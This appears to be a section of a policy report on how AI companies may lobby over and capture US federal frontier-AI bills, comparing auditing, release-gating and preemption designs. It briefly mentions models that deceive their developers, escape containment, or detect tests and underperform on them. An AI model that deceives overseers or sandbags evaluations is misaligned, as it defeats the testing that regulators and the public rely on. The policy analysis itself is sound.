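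The best counterexamples are from 2023, when Sam Altman proposed licences and Microsoft lobbied for them. An expensive licence could have discouraged small developers from growing past Altman's threshold.

Ball's claim is weaker for foreign competitors. Anthropic backed the chip caps and asked for a lower licence-free limit. Amazon and Microsoft supported a proposal to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. These measures would have made it harder for rivals to get the chips they need to compete, although there were also security arguments for them.

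A company also doesn't need to ask for a barrier to competitors if fixed compliance costs or officials' familiarity with the company would create one anyway. The cases are therefore reassuring about what companies have requested, but less so about what a licensing regime would do.

### The bills on the table

*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 4 June 2026) reported on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Seven weeks later, the two introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the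 revision.

Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then wrote a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the main comparison of the three proposals. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working on their own draft, but they were still far from a deal in October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

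The bills look unlikely to pass this year. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Much of the current lobbying is therefore about the text that sponsors will introduce next year.

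The clearest evidence of what a developer wants from such a bill is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
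| Who assesses models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| What stops a release | Government order | Lack of approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary | Federal court order, at Commerce's request |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Mostly overridden for frontier safety |

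Anthropic told reporters that its draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) credits the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research, but judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

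### Who is covered

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed guide to how Congress might set thresholds, though Trahan may have changed its numbers since. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Test | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or began to | Report on each new model, and report incidents |
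| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Published safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The June draft set the revenue test for large developers at $500 million. The July test also covers companies that spend heavily before they have much to sell. A laboratory with no revenue would still stay in the lowest tier, whatever it spent.

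The cases suggest that the dollar tests will change before the FLOP threshold does, and that companies will contest what counts as "AI-related development expenditures". A developer that spent $3.4 billion a year would total $10.2 billion over 36 months and need a permanent verifier. It could stay below the $10 billion line by classifying about 2 per cent of that spending as something else. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

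The July text would also give companies one official to lobby, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but could not lower them. A company that wants to escape a tier could ask the Under Secretary, but anyone who wants a tier to cover more companies would have to persuade Congress. I expect steady requests for higher thresholds, citing inflation and cheaper computing, as the banks cited economic growth. I would be wrong if most companies' comments on the first rules did not seek changes to the thresholds or their definitions, or if developers asked for lower thresholds so that the rules would cover their rivals.

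Start-ups and open-source developers will probably focus on another definition, that of "substantial modification". A substantial modification to a model would trigger a new report, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to define the term. SB 1047's opponents found their best argument on the same issue, when they questioned who is responsible for models that others have altered. If start-ups and open-source developers instead ask for a complete exemption for open models, they can cite the federal review's reported exemption as a precedent.

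Definitions of harm will attract attention too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to come from a "single incident". The July text added that requirement. The change excludes a model that contributes to many small disasters, but it also matches the state laws, so sponsors may have made it for consistency, without any lobbying. At the same time, they broadened the definition of a reportable incident to include some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

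Licensing would make each of these definitions matter more. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer just inside the boundary would need permission to sell, so I expect the hardest fight over coverage to be on that bill. The Great American AI Act poses a different problem because it covers more than safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft also includes bills on cybersecurity, the workforce, fraud and data centres. Groups with an interest in those bills could support the safety rules in return for clauses they want. This concern will prove misplaced if sponsors revive the larger package and its frontier rules survive unchanged.

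### Who runs the tests

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations. In the July text, each very large developer hires its own verifier, and the Under Secretary licenses and oversees the verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. In a market that small, a verifier could lose about a fifth of its potential business by offending one customer.

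Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, made a similar objection to Anthropic's draft. Without licences or standards, he wrote, auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. That condition covers each audit separately, so evaluators would still have an incentive to please developers who might hire them again.

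Companies will therefore probably accept outside evaluation but press for loose rules about who may do it, and Anthropic's draft supports that prediction. Accepting outside evaluation is a change from 2025, when the industry got audits removed from SB 53. The prediction would be wrong about developers in general if the others asked for strict licensing of verifiers, perhaps to stop a rival from buying an easy assessment.

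Verifiers will lobby as well, because a compulsory assessment creates their market. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the July bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. He argues that technology changes faster than fixed rules, so verifiers should be accountable for real outcomes. The White House may settle part of the question before Congress does. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audit firms that already have the work will have reason to oppose a switch to government testing.

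The SAFE AI Act would replace assessors chosen by developers with government evaluators, who would test models inside the companies before internal use as well as release. I expect developers to then seek influence through the evaluators' budget, access to secrets and future careers. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted that industry would pursue whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of their connections. Close access also doesn't guarantee quick action, since officials with such access to Silicon Valley Bank found its problems but acted slowly.

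The Institute for Security and Technology thought that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent, but that a release gate would be only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allowed. Keeping the agency short of staff would be an easy way to weaken the SAFE AI Act without changing its wording. Developers may instead ask for more evaluators, since a short-staffed office would delay their releases. If they do, the prediction about budgets is wrong.

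Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, supports government testing and could chair the committee from January. She set out her principles in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### Who can block a release

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act a model stays off the market until it gets approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can go on sale unless the government stops it. Developers would therefore need officials to approve every model under the MONITOR Act, and would lose sales for each day of delay.

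The drug cases suggest that companies will ask first for a deadline, then for automatic approval if officials miss it, and then for a faster queue for some models. A deadline would help every developer equally, but a faster queue would let officials favour one company and ask for something in return, as they did with drug prices and chip revenue. None of this has appeared yet in reported lobbying on the MONITOR Act. It would count against the prediction if developers accepted a review with no deadline, or if approval times, once there were enough to compare, depended only on the models' risk and complexity.

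With so few developers, it would take many years to collect enough decisions for a study like the one on tariff exclusions. Published reasons for each decision would be a better early test.

An emergency order is rarer but expensive. In the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. If a model earns $20 million a day, a 45-day order would cost its developer $900 million. Lobbying that cut the chance of such an order by 2 percentage points would then be worth $18 million, about nine times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

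Anthropic's draft supports the prediction that developers will try to narrow Commerce's power to block models. Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

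The company can fairly point to its experience with the June restriction, after which any developer might want a judge involved. But the court would also have to decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and a judge who must settle a technical dispute from scratch may take longer than an attacker needs to act.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require each company to "specify" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep to them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Because each company would first propose its own limits, each would have a reason to bargain separately. The bill's government-set safety standards would bind all companies alike, so I expect trade associations to fight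 the power to write them and then send engineers to shape them.

I expect the liability clause to be weakened first. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. I will be wrong about the federal bill if the clause reaches a floor vote intact. Most of the Act would also not take effect for 18 months, which leaves time for a campaign to postpone it. The EU's experience suggests that companies will ask for a delay if the government's standards are late, and that they will have a good argument for one.

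### Appeals

Appeal rights help every developer, so companies will probably ask for them together, and few legislators will object to the principle. They will disagree about whether a model can stay on sale during an appeal.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary could issue an order before any hearing. The developer could then ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to the federal courts in Washington afterwards. Anthropic's draft reverses this sequence, so the model would stay on sale until Commerce won. On the invented figures above, each extra day on sale is worth $20 million to the developer. Anthropic's proposal already supports the prediction that developers will contest this point, though companies with less to fear from the present administration may care less about it.

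The July text would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not cite such a risk in another letter like the one in June, though they might give a different reason. Security agencies have as much reason to lobby against that clause as developers have to defend it. If the clause survives without objection from the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies, I have overestimated how much they value their discretion.

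A right to appeal will probably produce fewer lawsuits than its supporters expect. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's supply chain label in court, but it privately negotiated an end to the June restriction. A company with another model due for review has a reason not to sue the reviewer. Frequent lawsuits under a new licensing law would show that this reason is weak.

### Preemption

The most visible changes in the bills have concerned state laws, and so far the industry has lost ground. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

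In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The narrower clause targeted laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar one in Illinois, and left general laws and child protection alone. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, then backed the bill, and Trahan credited its feedback (Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation still called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

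Campaigners with diffuse support and state officials who did not want to lose power won those changes. The industry still has the same aim. Anthropic's October draft would have gone further than the July bill by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

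I am therefore most confident that companies will renew their pressure on preemption. The evidence for this is Anthropic's draft, the repeated attempts at preemption in Congress, and the launch of Leading the Future. Companies that disagree about licences can still agree that they want one set of rules, so I expect them to lobby together and offer to accept tougher federal duties in exchange for preemption. I would be wrong if a frontier bill passed without preemption and the main trade associations did not seriously oppose it on that ground.

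The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft is the most likely place for preemption of state laws to return soon. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats fear Republicans will push through a bill of their choosing before they lose control of Congress. Thune controls the Senate's schedule until January, so a company that wants preemption has more reason to approach him now than later. If the senators publish a draft that leaves state laws in place, the forecast about preemption is wrong. If their draft overrides state laws in return for weak federal duties, its opponents will have only a few weeks to respond.

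## Designs that resist capture, and what they cost

Companies will press hardest on the bills in Congress wherever the text leaves an official or an auditor something to decide. Legislators can settle those points in advance by writing what *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls a rule, which has its content before anyone acts, like a speed limit. A standard gets its content afterwards, such as when someone decides whether a driver was going at a reasonable speed. (Despite its name, a uniform standard can take either form.) Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because people have to guess what they require and an adjudicator has to work it out case by case.

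A fixed rule pays for itself if it applies to enough cases before it goes out of date. Suppose a detailed list of safety tests costs an agency $30 million to write, a one-line duty to be "safe" costs almost nothing, and each ruling under the one-line duty costs the two sides $1 million more in total than a ruling under the list. The list pays off after 30 rulings. Five developers releasing two models a year each would take three years to reach 30, and the tests might be obsolete in 18 months. If developers also spent $1 million lobbying over each ruling under the one-line duty, the list would pay off after 15 rulings, or 18 months, but only if they spent nothing lobbying over the list itself. Frontier AI involves few decisions and changes fast, so the argument for fixed rules depends mainly on how much harm case-by-case bargaining does.

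Most remedies for capture turn some part of a standard into a rule. Kaplow argues that people follow the law more closely when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules. But any numerical threshold or list, even a new one, covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

### Reasons, appeals and public comments

If an agency publishes its criteria, explains each decision in writing and allows appeals, a rejected company can compare its treatment with a rival's. The tariff cases offer some evidence that these safeguards help, since donations predicted relief only where oversight was weaker.

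The main drawback is the time required. Publication can also help attackers, although an agency could publish which abilities it tests and the pass marks while keeping the test questions secret. The government has published neither the abilities nor the pass marks from its August framework for reviewing models.

US agencies generally write binding criteria by publishing a draft and inviting comments, which they must consider. One worry is that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in November in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They analysed 2,664 comments of two pages or more, submitted in response to 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then sorted the sources into research, law,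 government documents and websites.

Businesses sent the most comments of any group, 709, but supported them with less evidence than other organisations did. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations.

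The study counts citations but does not measure their quality or their effect on officials. A company's engineers may also know things that nobody has published. Industry may prevail even when it cites fewer sources. Tran and colleagues point out that it has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and they cite earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

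Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Written reasons have the same weakness, because a careful official can write a defensible explanation for a decision made on other grounds.

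### Thresholds that move and duties that rise

A legislature can let a formula or an independent body update a threshold, so that companies have no regular occasion to ask for a new number. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the idea from bank capital rules. Mehta's proposed measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do is

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

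where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1 and compare the model with the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10^26.

The formula's weakness is that developers can lobby over its inputs. A developer that persuaded officials to set its reach at 0.4 would cut its score by a fifth without changing the model. A formula based on compute alone leaves much less to dispute but measures danger poorly. Mehta also notes that a powerful model confined to a test environment would score close to zero, and so proposes a minimum value for reach.

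Mehta suggests an index of the speed of progress that officials would have to address in public but could depart from. Officials would keep some discretion, and the public could see when they used it. Giving the decision to an independent body doesn't remove politics either. Mehta points to the US council that designates financial companies as systemically important, which tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed partly reversing that change in 2026.

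Companies gain less from staying just under a threshold if their duties rise gradually with compute. Suppose a law requires 100 days of outside testing for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid all 100 days by trimming the run by 5 per cent. If the law instead required one day of testing for every 10^24 FLOP, the same trim would save about five days.

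Duties that phase in gradually can arrive too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's first Fed stress test did. Mehta would therefore measure AI developers over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten controls at once if a model crossed a danger level officials had declared in advance. That trigger gives developers a reason to want low test scores. Some models can also detect a test and lower their performance on it.

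### Deadlines, and what silence means

Without a deadline, an official can make a company wait until it offers something. A deadline prevents this but may rush the review, a danger that researchers still dispute in the case of drugs. It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency misses the deadline.

Under the 1938 US drug law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress replaced that rule in 1962 with a requirement for positive approval. Automatic approval gives a developer reason to lobby for a small agency budget or to send a large volume of documents in the last week, because it benefits when the agency is too overworked to object in time. Requiring positive approval lets officials gain power by doing nothing, since a product cannot be released until they act. On the earlier figure of $20 million a day in revenue, a ten-day delay would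 cost a developer $200 million.

Refusal is the safer default when the agency misses its deadline if a bad model could do irreversible harm, but it also holds up harmless models. A compromise would send late cases to a second panel with its own short deadline and keep the model off the market until the panel decides. The panel would need staff who might have little to do in most years, and companies and officials would argue over when an application was complete enough to start the clock.

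### Who chooses the auditor

Whoever makes the final decision relies on test results, often produced by people the companies chose. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

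Since 1996 the state had required such plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported their pollution. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant would typically cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

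Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
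- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met the legal limit when they did not. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the repeat measurements found 59 per cent above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the repeat measurements found only 19 per cent.

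Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly for the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Some false reporting remained under the new system, with auditors placing 39 per cent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

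Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, although a few very high readings under the old system account for part of that estimate. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly against plants far above the limits, which were the ones that cleaned up. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

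The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, to check on its behalf whether the company's designs met FAA requirements. A congressional investigation found that several of these representatives failed to pass on important safety information, AirInsight reported. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

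The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and called it the result of regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, which also blamed Boeing's mistaken engineering assumptions and secrecy. The FAA replied that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported. A single disaster with many causes cannot show how much using Boeing's own staff contributed, whereas the Gujarat experiment compared plants that differed only by chance. But the conflict of interest was stronger at Boeing, where the company paid the whole salary of the people checking the design.

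The FAA also certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design, so it mainly reviewed what had changed. Experts told a committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that certifying it as a new aircraft would not have brought closer scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". An international panel warned that a review limited to changes can miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft. AI developers modify their models far more often than Boeing modifies its aircraft, and every "substantial modification" will raise the same question of whether to review the whole model or only the change.

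### Applying the lesson to AI audits

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the biggest developers would hire their verifiers much as the Gujarat plants hired their auditors. Congress could instead copy the Gujarat experiment by having an agency assign verifiers at random, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

With about five frontier developers, repeating one audit in five would mean about one repeat a year, too few to deter falsification. The agency would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. If a verifier had falsified five of 200 tests, a random recheck of 40 would include at least one of the five about two times in three.

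A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but some of an AI auditor's judgments, such as whether a company's plan for guarding its models is adequate, are matters of opinion. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore draw them towards whatever the agency could recheck. Choosing verifiers by lot might pass over the best-qualified one, and rotating them would expose each developer's secrets to more outsiders.

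In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private firms a larger role in regulation. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark think that governments cannot build the necessary testing technology, and that industry standards leave value judgements to people whom voters cannot remove. Under their scheme, competition among regulators would lead to investment in better technology, while elected governments would keep control of the goals. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

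Companies would still pick and pay their regulator, so the Gujarat problem could return. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the private regulators against the required outcomes. That could work for frequent harms, such as the fraudulent transactions a bank lets through. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the government might discover that a regulator had been lax only when one happened. Assigning regulators by lot would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also weaken the competition that makes the proposal attractive. Private regulators could still compete for licences, and companies could then be assigned by lot to the licensed ones.

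*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers could submit to government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among these bodies. But a strict body would still have to keep developers who could move to a rival or leave the scheme altogether, and the threat to leave would work much as the threat not to sign the EU's Code of Practice did. Ball wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

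### Technical staff, contacts and job moves

An agency with its own engineers can repeat a company's tests instead of taking its word for the results. But managers can overrule those engineers. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the congressional findings on the 737 MAX quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A law could require the agency to publish its engineers' conclusions and make any manager who overrules them give signed reasons. Staff might then write more cautiously, and the agency would still have to compete with AI companies on pay.

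If officials publish logs of their outside contacts, a company can see that a rival has spoken to them and can respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted such logs for tariff exclusions in 2019. But a log covers only the officials required to keep it. Nvidia's chief executive made his case about chips to the president, in a meeting that an agency's log would not have recorded. Immediate publication could also scare off a researcher who wanted to report a dangerous flaw in confidence, so an agency might have to delay some entries.

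Limits on moving between the agency and industry give officials less reason to please a future employer. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, added a former Treasury official to its board while it was lobbying for a higher threshold. Such limits also make it harder for the agency to recruit. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency would cost the engineer $1.6 million.

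Recusal is a less burdensome safeguard. In Mehta's proposal, technical staff from the laboratories would take turns serving in the groups that respond to dangerous findings, under recusal rules. With so few laboratories, however, recusing one laboratory's staff would often leave its case partly to people on loan from its competitors.

### Public advocates and overlapping authority

Funding a public advocate solves Olson's problem by paying someone to act for people who each have too little at stake to act themselves. In the earlier example, a $1 million effort by an advocate would be worth an expected four cents to each person but $10 million to the group. Many US states already fund offices that argue for consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices.

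The study of public comments suggests that an AI advocate would help most if it had a right to attend meetings with developers and to appeal against approvals. Money for more written evidence would help less, because universities and civil society groups already supply plenty. The advocate's weakness is that its opponents can ask legislators to cut its budget. Nobody can be sure what the public wants, and an advocate might mostly represent the campaign groups that follow the subject.

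Where state and federal authority overlap, a company that wants weaker rules has to lobby successfully at both levels. If lobbying had a 30 per cent chance of weakening each of two laws, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 9 per cent chance of weakening both. But overlap also makes mistaken refusals more likely. If each of two regulators independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a model, a developer that needed both approvals would face a 19 per cent chance of a wrongful block.

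State and federal decisions are also not fully independent. New York's governor took much of her AI law from California's, including concessions that companies had won there. Duplicate paperwork burdens small developers most. Governments can reduce it by accepting one another's approvals, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for the private regulators they propose, but a company would then need to win over only the most lenient government.

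### A strong regulator in the wrong hands

Many of these remedies protect an agency from companies, but some also make it easier for a government to use the agency to punish a company. An agency that assigns auditors could send the harshest ones to a company that has criticized the president. If no response from the agency counts as a refusal, officials could hold up a model for 30 days without putting anything in writing.

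Democratic donors' poor record of winning tariff exclusions and the Pentagon's label on Anthropic suggest that the danger is real, although neither case involved a regulator built for AI safety. Ball argues against a single central regulator, partly for reasons of political economy.

Legislators could divide the power by having one body run the tests, another decide, and a court review the decision. Emergency orders could expire unless officials renewed them with published evidence. A public lottery is hard to rig, and published pass marks make unequal treatment visible. But in a real emergency, each extra signature keeps a dangerous model on the market longer. No arrangement protects fully against both companies and presidents. Close oversight by elected officials makes an agency easier for them to misuse, but without it fewer people can correct the agency if the industry captures it.

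### Redrafting a clause

A bill might contain this sentence:

> The Agency may approve the release of a frontier model if it is safe, on such conditions as it thinks fit.

Almost every phrase gives someone an opening.

| Wording | Opening for pressure |
|---|---|
| "The Agency" | Developers or the White House can go over the examiners' heads |
| "may" | Officials can sit on an application until the developer offers something |
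| "release" | Developers can call a wide launch a preview |
| "frontier model" | Developers near the boundary can argue that their model is ordinary |
| "safe" | Developers can pick friendly testers, and officials can be stricter with firms they dislike |
| "such conditions as it thinks fit" | Officials can ask for money or investment, and firms can offer them |
| No mention of reasons or appeal | Rivals and the public cannot compare decisions |

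A version that closes most of these openings is much longer:

1. A developer must obtain the Agency's approval before it gives anyone except its testers outside access to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
2. A developer must apply again once further training since the last approval exceeds 10^25 FLOP in total. The tester must then examine the whole model.
3. The Agency shall publish the abilities it tests for and a pass mark for each. It may change these, or the numbers in this section, only by a rule open to public comment. No change affects an application already made.
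4. The Agency shall draw the tester by public lot from those it licenses, pay the tester from a fund to which all developers contribute, and repeat a random fifth of the tests.
5. The Agency shall approve a model that passes every test. If a model fails a test, the Agency shall either refuse approval or set conditions that reduce the risk the test measures. It may set no other conditions.
6. The Agency shall decide within 60 days of an application, publish its reasons, including its engineers' conclusions, and log every contact about the case. If it misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased and a standing panel shall decide within 15 days.
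7. The developer or the public advocate may appeal to a federal court. The decision stands during the appeal.
8. The Agency may hold back a model that has passed, once and for up to 30 days, if its chief scientist signs a finding of danger that no test covers.

The Agency can no longer refuse a model that passes every test but still alarms its engineers. It can hold the model for 30 days, but writing a new test into the rules would probably take longer. Officials can no longer clear an obviously harmless model in an afternoon, or ask a developer to give hospitals early access in exchange for approval, even if that would be useful. A dangerous model needs no approval if it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP or if a company uses it only internally. Frequent small updates also escape review until they add up to 10^25 FLOP.

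Lobbying would shift to the pass marks. Under the original sentence, five developers each releasing two models a year would have had ten chances a year to bargain. Now they would mostly have to argue in public over one set of pass marks, and any softening would also help their competitors. They could still bargain individually over the conditions set after a failed test, and an official could still use the 30-day hold against a company out of favour. Legislators who feared misuse of the hold more than an unforeseen danger could delete the last paragraph, but the first model with a new kind of dangerous ability would then go on sale as soon as it passed the old tests.
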